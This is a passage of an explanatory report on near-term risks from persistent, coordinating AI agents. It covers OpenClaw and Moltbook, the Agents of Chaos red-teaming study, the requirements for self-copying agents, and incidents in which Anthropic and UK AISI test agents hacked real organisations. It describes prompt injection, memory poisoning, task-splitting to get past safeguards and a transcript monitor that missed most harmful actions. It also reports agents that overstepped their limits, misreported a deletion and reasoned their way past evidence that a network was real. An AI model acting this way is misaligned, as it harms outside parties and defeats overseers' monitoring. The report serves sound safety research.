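# Risks from persistent, coordinating AI agents in the near term

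## What persistence, coordination and action add to the risk from AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that carries out a task over many steps by acting on computer systems. People use agents to write software, operate websites, look for security flaws and run errands online. Some agents now work for days, carry notes and passwords from one job to the next, and share networks with many other agents. Some researchers who study these agents argue that this combination could cause serious harm before any AI system matches people in every area or takes over AI research.

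Many forecasts of AI catastrophe depend on a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a company or forecaster believes a new class of danger begins, and on a timeline for when AI will reach it. In the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, for example, the turning point is the automation of AI research. The argument about agents instead concerns the period before AI reaches such thresholds, and it depends on the system around a model as much as on the model itself.

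### How an agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. If someone asks a chatbot how to delete a folder, it writes instructions, and the folder remains until someone follows them. An agent can delete the folder itself because its model is connected to ordinary software called a harness. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a mailbox. The model writes out a step in a form the harness can execute. The harness executes it and adds the result (a file listing, an error message, the text of a web page) to the model's input, and the model uses that result to write the next step. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the harness hits a limit on time or money. A run is one agent's work on one task, from start to stop. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, the harness may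 also save notes to files or a database, called the agent's memory, and feed the relevant ones back later.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes such an arrangement as S = (M, H, E, U): the model M, the harness H, the environment E in which it acts, and the person or institution U that gives it a task and the authority to carry it out. The system S can become far more dangerous without any change to M if someone changes the harness or moves the agent from a sandbox (an isolated computer environment for training or testing) to a live database. SWE-agent, a coding agent, illustrates the effect of the harness. Its designers gave it commands for browsing and editing files that suited a language model, and this interface alone made a material difference to its performance. S does not include the other people whom an agent's actions affect. For example, the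 owner of a website that an agent rewrites has delegated nothing to it and may not know that it exists.

Much of what looks like an agent's initiative comes from the harness. Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *Artificial Id* that designers commonly fix in advance when a run starts, what the goal is, how the system checks the result, when to retry and when to stop. For example, a harness on a timer starts its agent at the scheduled time whether or not the task still makes sense.

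In a 2025 essay, SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues that AI agents are less predictable than earlier autonomous systems, which followed a known set of rules. An agent built on a language model may respond to the same input in different ways on different occasions. One successful test is therefore weaker evidence about the agent's next run than it would be for a thermostat.

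### What persists

Persistence means that an agent continues over time, whether by working at length on one task, storing memory, or keeping credentials and permissions. A system can have one of these without the others, and Zhu and Cai want developers to report them separately because the term "long-term agent" doesn't specify which ones a system has.

Task persistence lets a job pause and resume, or continue while its owner does other things. Memory persistence keeps observations from one encounter to the next. In Generative Agents, a simulated town of 25 language-model characters, each character kept a running record of events, drew conclusions from it and planned its day accordingly. Skill persistence keeps procedures. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, built a library of working code that it could reuse in later tasks. Authority persistence, which matters most for harm, means that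 the agent still holds a password, access token or standing permission after the exchange in which someone granted it.

An agent's notes and its permissions can persist separately. If an agent holds the administrator's password to a company's database, deleting its notes doesn't stop the next run from erasing the database. Revoking the password does, even if the agent still has notes describing the database in detail. The two can overlap, since an agent may save a password in its notes. A permission also keeps working after the reasons for it have lapsed, for example because the policy has changed or the system now serves people nobody had in mind. Zhu and Cai therefore want durable permissions to come with conditions for renewal, a budget, a means of revocation and an audit record.

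Repetition makes this worse. If each run succeeds with probability *p* and runs are independent, the probability that *k* runs in a row all succeed is *p*^*k*. Zhu and Cai use this formula to explain why agents that often succeed once do much less well when they must succeed every time. An agent that succeeds 99 times in 100 has only about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 daily runs without a failure. Most failures do no harm, but a person who grants a standing permission may be thinking of only one run, even though the permission covers all of them.

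How long an agent runs does not by itself determine how dangerous it is. An agent that reads the weather forecast every hour for a year is persistent but harmless, while an agent with an administrator's password can do real damage in ten minutes. Shkolnikov makes a related distinction between the length of a run and what carries over from one run to another, and considers the second more important.

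The best-known measure in the field is the "time horizon", which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes for many models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it is calculated. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A horizon of five hours therefore means that the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes skilled people five hours. It does not mean that the agent ran for five hours (agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete), or that anyone could safely leave it alone for that long. The estimates are also imprecise. In January METR (2026) cautioned that its figure for the model Claude Opus 4.5, about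 4 hours 49 minutes, had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

A time horizon also doesn't measure what a group of agents can do. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This makes sense for measuring one model's skill, but it leaves out how much a thousand agents can do together.

### Coordination and reach

Agents coordinate when they adjust their behavior in response to one another, whether or not their operators intended it. They can do this by sending messages, which count as unsanctioned communication if their operators meant to keep the agents apart. Shkolnikov also describes stigmergy, in which one agent changes a shared file, database or piece of code and another responds to the change. Ants do this with scent trails. Agents built on language models can leave richer traces, such as a plan or a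 working program, and the agent that left the trace may have stopped hours before another finds it. So an operator who wants to keep agents apart has to block every place where one agent can write and another can read, which takes much more work than switching off a chat function.

More agents do not always do better work. Zhu and Cai cite a 2026 comparison in which single agents matched or beat several multi-agent arrangements on multi-step reasoning when both had the same computing budget. They also cite a study in which models debating a problem drifted away from it. Copies of one model share their training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes and are poor at checking each other's work. A group of agents may therefore be less capable than its size suggests, but if one agent accepts an error, the others may accept it too.

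Reach is the set of accounts, networks, tools and people that an agent's actions can affect. An agent can reach people by hiring them. On RentAHuman, an online marketplace, it can advertise a paid task, accept an applicant, inspect evidence of the work and release the money. A February 2026 study reported by Zhu and Cai counted 303 offers there and traced 99 of them to the software channels that agents use. Tasks on the site included impersonating someone and getting round authentication checks. The study is weak evidence of how common such hiring is, because it covers one marketplace at one time and a person's own script can use the same channels. Even so, confining an agent to a computer does not limit what it can pay people to do.

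### Worms, botnets and human attackers

A computer worm also persists, spreads and acts without human direction, but it follows a method its author wrote in advance, and it stops spreading when engineers fix the flaw it exploits. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe similar limits on botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers with static strategies, and on teams of human hackers, whose speed depends on how fast people can coordinate. They expect these limits to constrain agents less, because a group of agents could plan, divide the work and change tactics when a defence blocks them. However, an agent needs a large model running somewhere, usually in a data centre whose owner can cut it off, whereas a worm runs on the machines it infects.

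The distinctive risk here is harm that nobody ordered, which agents cause while doing a legitimate task for a legitimate operator. Human attackers also use agents, but in those cases someone intends the harm and the system does what that person wants. SIPRI warns that interaction between agents can produce unordered harm even when each agent acts in line with its user's aims. The distinction is not always sharp, because an attacker can hide instructions in material that an agent reads (prompt injection), and agents may then pass those instructions to one another. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, one doctored image was enough to compromise a network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps required grew only with the logarithm of the network's size.

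### How groups of agents fail

Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort failures in groups of AI agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents fail despite having the same goal. In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early language model, on different rules of the road. One learned to pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to pull to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Without the extra training, the models failed twice.

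Conflict here means any outcome, among agents with partly different goals, that could be better for one of them without being worse for another. Overfishing is the classic case. GovSim, a 2024 test, recreates this problem with agents that share a lake, a pasture or a pollution allowance. Each agent gains in the short run by taking more than the resource can sustain. Even the most advanced of the 15 language models tested prevented the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

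Collusion is undesirable cooperation. Starting in 2017, many German petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing algorithms. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all non-monopoly markets. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to keep prices high together. Algorithms can do this without being instructed to, simply because it is profitable.

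The models in the first two examples are old for this field, and current ones would probably do better. Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion are different because they stem from the agents' goals, which more capable agents may pursue more effectively. Hammond and colleagues also count it as collusion when agents that were never rivals work together towards a shared goal in ways that people would not want.

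They add seven risk factors, which can lead to any of the three failures:

- Information asymmetries: one agent has knowledge that another lacks, and may have reason to conceal it.
- Network effects: a small change in some agents or their connections alters what the whole network does.
- Selection pressures: training, or the choices of developers and users, favours undesirable traits such as aggression or deceit.
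- Destabilising dynamics: agents that react to one another set off feedback loops, as trading programs did when they aggravated the US stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make credible promises miss mutual gains, while agents that can may use the same power for threats.
- Emergent agency: a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: large numbers of agents open new methods of attack and offer attackers new targets.

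A 2024 study by Jones and colleagues, summarised by Hammond and colleagues, suggests how AI models can do more harm together than alone. The researchers, acting as an adversary, divided forbidden tasks between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one with few. When the task was to write code with security holes, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the two together succeeded 43% of the time. As of February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of advanced agents forming a dangerous collective by themselves, and they called their discussion of that possibility speculative.

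### The argument for concern

Set out as premises, the case runs like this:

1. Agents now persist, through long tasks, stored memory and lasting permissions.
2. They act on live computer systems, and their accounts and tools give them reach.
3. They meet other agents and adjust to them, sometimes where their operators meant to keep them apart.
4. The harm that agents can do depends on these properties as well as on the skill of any one model.
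5. At the level of skill that models have now or will have shortly, these properties can be enough for serious harm.
6. Therefore serious harm can come before AI reaches human-level generality or automates AI research.

The first three premises are empirical, and the evidence for them is good, with a reservation about the first. Zhu and Cai found much better evidence of agents completing bounded jobs than of agents managing obligations over weeks or months.

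The fourth is partly a matter of how one thinks about risk, and few would reject it outright. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that danger depends on a combination of conditions, including capability, autonomy, access, persistence and weak safeguards, rather than simply rising with capability. They add that people can struggle to control quite limited systems if these are numerous enough or are involved in important decisions. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, also provides direct evidence. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the OpenAI agents involved reached milestones together that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

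The fifth premise is the disputed one. A sceptic can accept the premises before it and still argue that lack of skill may limit the risk. If the factors multiply, low skill keeps the product low however many agents there are and however long they last, and a thousand unskilled agents with passwords would mostly cause damage that people can repair. The reply is that the necessary skill can be narrow, since an agent can be very good at breaking into computer systems while being much worse than people in other fields. Settling the dispute requires evidence about how much damage actual agents do and how quickly people stop them.

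The meaning of "serious" also needs a limit. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that severe disruption is a weaker claim than human extinction, which would also require the harm to spread and intervention, survival and recovery to fail. Someone who thinks that only far more capable AI could cause extinction can still accept the conclusion at line 6.

The near term here is a stage of capability with no fixed dates. Agents can already complete long technical tasks, but people still direct AI research and models remain much weaker than people at some kinds of work. The end of this stage is getting closer and harder to locate. By May 2026 METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that abilities relevant to AI research were also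 getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse at work that required judgment, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. The article also mentions a METR study from earlier that month suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. If that is right, the automation of AI research has partly begun, and the later a harmful incident occurs, the less it can support the claim that such harm comes before that automation.

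## OpenClaw and Moltbook: personal agents with lasting memory on a shared network

OpenClaw is an AI agent that anyone can download and run on their own computer. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025 and renamed it several times, settling on OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. The same week, Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion site where such agents could post to one another. Ordinary people could now run an agent with lasting memory and real passwords, and let it exchange posts with thousands of others. Within days, people were making extravagant claims about what the agents were doing.

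### How OpenClaw works

The owner of an OpenClaw agent picks a language model, often one that a company runs and charges for. OpenClaw connects the model to messaging apps, tools, files and a schedule, and the owner texts requests to the agent. The agent can manage a calendar, buy things, do research online and install software it needs for a new task. On a personal computer, it has access by default to all the files, credentials and services on the machine (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*, 2026).

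OpenClaw stores an agent's memory in plain text files. One sets the agent's personality, and others hold its operating instructions and facts about its owner. OpenClaw adds these to the model's input at every turn. The agent also keeps a long-term memory file and daily logs, which it can search. When a conversation grows too long for the model, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save what matters, then compresses the older part. The agent can edit all these files, including its instructions.

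Two features let an OpenClaw agent act while its owner is away. By default, a "heartbeat" prompts the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention. Scheduled jobs run at set times, for example to send a summary of the day's appointments each morning.

### Why the combination is dangerous

An OpenClaw agent that manages its owner's email can see private data, such as bank letters and password resets. It also reads untrusted content, because anyone can write to the owner, and it can communicate with the outside world by sending email. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. A stranger's message may include an instruction to forward the bank letters, and the model receives it in the same stream of text as the owner's requests. If the model follows it, the agent sends the letters from its own account,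 without anyone having to break into the computer.

Removing any one of the three would block the theft, but an email assistant that can't read incoming mail or send replies is not much use. Better training helps, since models can learn to recognise suspicious requests. Shapira and colleagues still consider the weakness structural, because a language model has no reliable way to tell instructions from data or to check who wrote them.

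A planted instruction loses its effect on an agent without memory when the conversation ends, but an agent with lasting memory may copy the instruction into its notes and act on it weeks later, when the original message is gone and the owner has no obvious way to trace the cause. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, use the term memory poisoning for putting malicious content into an agent's long-term memory to influence what it does later. They also describe a memory failure that needs no attacker. When software compresses a long conversation, it may drop a safety instruction such as "confirm before acting", and the agent then continues without it.

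### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook looks like Reddit. Agents start threads, reply, vote and follow one another in topic communities. An owner registers an agent and confirms the link with a post on X. The agent then reads and writes through the site's programming interface. People can browse, but only agents are meant to take part. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) describes the usual routine, in which an agent wakes at intervals of four hours or more, browses the site, decides whether to write something and goes dormant again. Owners had signed their agents up for this, so the communication was authorized. But every post was untrusted content, and agents with access to private data read these posts on a schedule.

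By January 31 the site was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day. Agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a lobster-themed religion and drafted manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity." The Center for AI Safety's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* cited posts that had alarmed observers, including proposals for a language that humans couldn't understand and one agent's list of what it would need to survive without its owner. It also relayed, without giving evidence, an allegation that an agent had locked its owner out of all accounts to go on "saving the environment".

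*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) draws on 68,228 posts from Moltbook's first twelve days, of which 58% were spam for creating cryptocurrency tokens. Four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments in Li's data. Long exchanges were rare, since 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and agents that received a comment almost never commented in return.

### How many agents there were

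Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026) recorded Moltbook's data from late January to mid-April in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers nearly the same period. Both papers' counts are far below the millions reported in headlines.

| Date in 2026 | Agents | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | over 150,000 | registered | Li |
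| Start of February | 1.5 million | registered | Li |
| About February 9 | 2.45 million | registered | *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* |
| March 29 | 175,036 | seen posting or commenting | *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* |
| April 14 | 175,886 | seen posting | Gautam and colleagues |
| June 6 | 2,895,874 | registered | Moltbook |
| June 6 | 206,839 | verified by a human owner | Moltbook |

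The early totals meant little because the site did not limit registrations, so one person could create any number of agents with a short script. Wiz, a security company, found the site's database open to anyone and learned from it that the 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 each. Moltbook later removed duplicates and began to show the number of agents with a verified owner beside the total. Many of the agents without a verified owner never did anything. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counts 184,909 active agents and attributes the gap between that figure and the total to accounts that were inactive or not autonomous.

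### Who wrote the posts

Verification shows that an agent has an owner, but not who wrote its posts. The news site 404 Media found that the open database let anyone post as any agent, and a reporter for *Wired* got onto Moltbook by copying the commands that agents use.

Li tried to estimate the human share from timing. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, but the intervals become uneven when a person prompts it at irregular times. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average, and classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell between.

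After the site's 44-hour shutdown at the start of February, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with uneven timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the site came back, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits Li's reading, but owners who watch their agents closely would reconnect first whether or not they wrote the posts.

These percentages are rough. Shapira and colleagues, who ran OpenClaw agents in the same period, found that scheduled tasks often failed to start, which would make an autonomous agent's timing look human. A person's script can also post human-written text at even intervals. Even an agent left alone works from its owner's files, which, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026), determine what the agent professes to believe, how it writes and which topics it takes up.

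There is stronger evidence that the famous posts were not the work of autonomous agents. Li traced six viral themes to the accounts that started them and found no clearly autonomous agent behind any of them. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, looked into the three most popular screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two came from accounts linked to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. The most dramatic posts are therefore very little evidence of what agents do when left to themselves.

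### The argument about private agent networks

Some people who accept all this still think Moltbook mattered, because the system that carried the posts was real even if the posts were role-play. They are plainly right about one kind of danger, since a post can carry a harmful instruction whether a person or an agent wrote it, and an agent role-playing a rebel can leak a real password. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, found prompt injections in 2.6% of the content they examined. *When Agents Talk* documents people who got around the site's checks to run spam and prompt-injection campaigns.

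A more ambitious version concerns private agent networks, which would be loose populations of agents with many different owners. The agents would exchange messages that no single monitor can see, keep memory between runs, copy useful behavior from one another, and act by paying for things or hiring people. Proponents claim that the parts of such a network exist, but not that the network itself does. For instance, Moltbook supplied a population of agents, and AgentDM, a messaging service for agents, does not monitor what they send. A company that runs a thousand agents can read their logs and stop them all, but nobody can do this when a thousand people run one agent each.

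Proponents expect the early gains to come on tasks with an automatic test of success, such as whether a payment clears or a password works. Many agents can try many methods on these tasks, and the methods that work can spread. Proponents expect much smaller gains where success depends on judgment, because agents built on the same few models have the same blind spots.

The argument is weakest where it moves from separate services to a working network. Different groups built these services, and no one has shown that agents can combine them. Some proponents argue that with so many agents, some must be colluding privately, but that depends on how often any one agent would attempt it. On Moltbook, 85.9% of first contacts between agents came from browsing new posts, not from one agent seeking out another. OpenAI's agents did later use a public wiki as a message board, but they belonged to one company.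 A single documented network would confirm the argument, while failing to find one, for however long, would not refute it. The argument does identify a real gap in oversight. If agents with different owners began to coordinate, the companies that supply their models might be the only ones able to notice, and each would see only its own customers.

### Agents of Chaos

Moltbook had no experimental controls, so an experiment from the same weeks is better evidence of how such agents behave. Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines, with email accounts, access to a Discord chat server and no restrictions on which commands they could run. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. The paper, published in February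 2026, describes eleven failures, one of which happened after the two weeks, and five cases in which attacks did not work.

The agents had owners but did most of what anyone asked, provided it didn't look harmful. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number, then passed on the full text of the email that contained it. A researcher tried adopting an owner's display name. This failed in a channel where the agent could compare account numbers with earlier messages, but it worked in a new private channel, where the agent deleted its memory and instruction files and handed over administrator access.

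In one case of memory poisoning, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text and later added "holidays" with prescribed behavior. When the researcher reminded Ash to check the date, Ash followed the new text and tried to talk another agent into shutting down. When the researcher added a list of banned members, Ash removed people from the server. Ash also sent the link to another agent without being told to, so the poisoned instructions could have spread further.

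Other damage came from clumsiness. A researcher who did not own Ash asked it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed wiping its entire local mail setup, and did so once the researcher approved. It reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server. When asked to monitor a file, Ash left two background programs running with no end point. It also published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. This last case is closer to an agent causing harm that nobody told it to cause.

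The agents resisted some attacks. They rejected instructions hidden in images and encoded text, and one refused to forge a sender's address however the researcher framed the request. Contact between agents can also spread caution as well as bad instructions. One agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation, and the two agreed on a stricter policy.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for single examples of failure, so their study gives no failure rate. The software was at an early stage, and a careful owner would have granted the agents less access. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used heartbeats or scheduled jobs to pursue a goal, even when told to act autonomously. Bugs partly explain this, but the pattern continued after an upgrade fixed some of the scheduling problems. The harm came from stored memory and standing permissions,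 usually when a person pressed the agent, and very little came from agents pursuing their own projects.

### Could a personal agent copy itself?

An OpenClaw agent could copy itself by uploading a few text files to another server, installing OpenClaw there and connecting the copy to a model. Those files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. The rest of OpenClaw is free to download, and the model can stay in its owner's data centre. Discussions of self-copying AI usually assume that a model would have to steal its own weights, the file of numbers that training produces. That would be much harder, because the weights can take up a terabyte and companies guard them.

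Keeping that copy going without an owner is harder. It would need:

- a server, which free hosting plans can provide at first
- access to a capable model, through an account that the provider doesn't close
- an income, once the free allowances run out
- a way past the identity and anti-bot checks that guard new accounts
- a tendency to keep acting when nobody gives it instructions

Current agents can already upload files and install software, but they lack a dependable way to pay for a capable model and keep access to it. Automaton, a project that its makers advertise as self-replicating, was still far from solving this in 2026. One of its agents received 45 payments of a tenth of a cent each and spent about $156 on computing, nearly all of it from a single backer. Moltbunker promised a network where agents could launch copies of themselves with no gatekeeper, but it had no working demonstration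 and may have been a cryptocurrency scam. The passivity that Shapira and colleagues saw is a second obstacle, though an owner could make an agent less passive by writing different instructions.

If copies did begin to survive, selection could make the problem worse. Agents can rewrite their own files, so copies would differ, and those better at finding money or avoiding detection would become more common without anyone designing them. The copies might also be hard to eliminate, as some malware has been. Police from eight countries seized the servers behind the Emotet malware in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year.

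As long as a self-copying agent needs a leading commercial model, the few companies that provide these models can cut it off, if they can identify it among the enormous volume of legitimate traffic. A copy that used a freely downloadable model would escape that control, but it would need much more powerful hardware. In early 2026 freely downloadable models were poor at long tasks, but the best are now only some months behind the leading commercial models, so the providers' control is weakening.

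### What became of them

Moltbook is still online but much quieter. It had 12.1 million comments by about February 9 and 14.3 million by March 29, so the rate fell from roughly a million a day to about 45,000. The number of new active agents fell to a few tens a day, according to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*. In February the site added a puzzle that language models solve faster than people, although a person can have a model solve it. Meta bought Moltbook on March 10 and moved its team into the company's AI division.

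OpenClaw has done better. Steinberger now works at OpenAI, and the project continues under a foundation. An iPhone app released in June lets owners approve an agent's actions by voice, according to a report quoted in Tsai's *OpenClaw 2.0* (2026). InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that version 2.0 came out on August 30 with changes to memory, security and collaboration, among other things. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) lists full backups among the additions in an October release.

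Larger companies have also taken up the design. In September Nat Friedman, a head of product at Meta, said the company's Muse assistant was "heavily inspired" by OpenClaw, according to ClawBeat's *Meta admits Muse's likeness to OpenClaw isn't a coincidence* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. Muse uses the same name as OpenClaw for the file that sets an agent's personality. Meta hopes to bring this kind of assistant to billions of people.

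## Agents that went beyond their tests alone: the Anthropic incidents and the UK trials

The OpenClaw agents in *Agents of Chaos* did most of their damage when a person pressured them. In 2026, agents being tested at Anthropic and at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, attacked real computer systems and real people without that pressure. Each was given a hacking exercise to solve and continued outside it. Almost all of them worked alone, so these cases indicate how much harm persistence and reach can cause without coordination.

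### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it described on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers all four and reports that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

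The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built all of them. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. They also did not specify which systems were off limits. The filters that stop Anthropic's public models from hacking were off, as is usual in such tests. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models left the test environment through a connection that was already open, although ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) describes them as breaking out of an isolated environment.

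The earliest incident, in January, involved an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times. Meanwhile, it looked for other ways to reach the flag and got into an outside party's machine. It took administrator control with a password it found there, changed settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended when its computing allowance ran out.

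Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In four runs it failed, found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that company instead. Across these runs, the model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' records and deleted an account. Anthropic considered this incident the most serious in impact of the three it knew about in July.

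Claude Mythos 5's behavior worries Anthropic most. Its fictional scenario included a document with instructions for employees to install a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. The model published a malicious package under that name so that its target would install it. This took more than 1,300 actions, including a search for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed to register an account. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One company's system leaked credentials to the model, which used them to get into that company's live database. The model was preparing another package when the session timed out.

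The fourth model was an unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. The model then ran a long series of checks on whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet, and searched nearby network addresses for the flag. It assumed the machines there were other contestants' targets and broke into one, which belonged to a real company. It eventually recognised the company's name and stopped.

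The known harm is unauthorised access, exposed data and some altered or deleted records. By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. The agents in those three incidents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so the break-ins did not require great skill.

Anthropic found no coordination between agents in any of the incidents. Four runs of Opus 4.7 picked the same wrong company, but copies of one model often make the same mistakes. Someone who saw only the attacks might well have mistaken them for a joint operation.

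### Why an agent may go on treating a real network as a simulation

Anthropic identifies two recurring behaviors. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

Opus 4.7 acted recklessly even though it did not believe it was in a simulation. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers paused the run and asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had granted that authorisation, it conceded every time that it had none. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access cut the share of replays in which the model accessed the site from 69% to 23%, and in nearly all of the replays where it still did so, it only read data.

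Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Early in the run, it wrote in its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) that PyPI's defences against bots smelled "like the REAL internet". One action later, it wrote that publishing the package on the real site would be wrong, then concluded that the site was probably simulated.

The model had some excuse for thinking the systems were simulated. According to its instructions, there was no internet access, and many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated. The model also took the systems' 2026 date as proof that they were staged. A model's training data ends months before anyone uses the model, so the real date can look fake to it.

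These excuses don't explain why Mythos 5 read the evidence so one-sidedly. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the run, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the run itself, the model clearly said that the system was real following only about 1% of its actions. The comparison exaggerates the bias, since the copies were answering a direct question and had not read the instruction about the internet. But the gap is very large, and the model also interpreted contrary evidence as part of the exercise. For example, when security scanners began installing its package, it took them for scripted actors.

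A further experiment suggests that the simulation story wasn't why the model continued. Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the network was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

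The model's recent actions strongly influenced what it did next. In replays, Anthropic inserted a reminder to leave alone any system that the task did not name. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it also affected how the model interpreted new evidence. Besides giving an agent more time to cause harm, persistence may therefore weaken earlier instructions, because over hundreds of actions the agent's record of what it has done can come to outweigh them.

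Having no way to quit makes this worse. The early Opus 4.6 was inclined to stop but couldn't. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it every time, within four turns of finding its target gone.

It is unclear whether Mythos 5 in some sense knew that the network was real. Using tools that interpret a model's internal activity, Anthropic found a "this is real" signal in 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called its environment simulated. These tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

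Whatever lay behind it, the agent's stated reasoning made its actions harder for a monitor to catch. Anthropic uses a language model to review agents' transcripts after the fact. When it tried this monitor on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The hacking filters on Anthropic's public models would have done better, blocking all three of the incidents disclosed in July.

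### The UK trials

AISI conducted the runs between July 25 and 28 and disclosed them on August 4. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two practice networks by having seven models attempt a hacking challenge on them, 122 times in all. It isolated the agents from its other systems but deliberately gave them internet access and turned off the developers' hacking filters, to measure the most the models could do. It did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people online.

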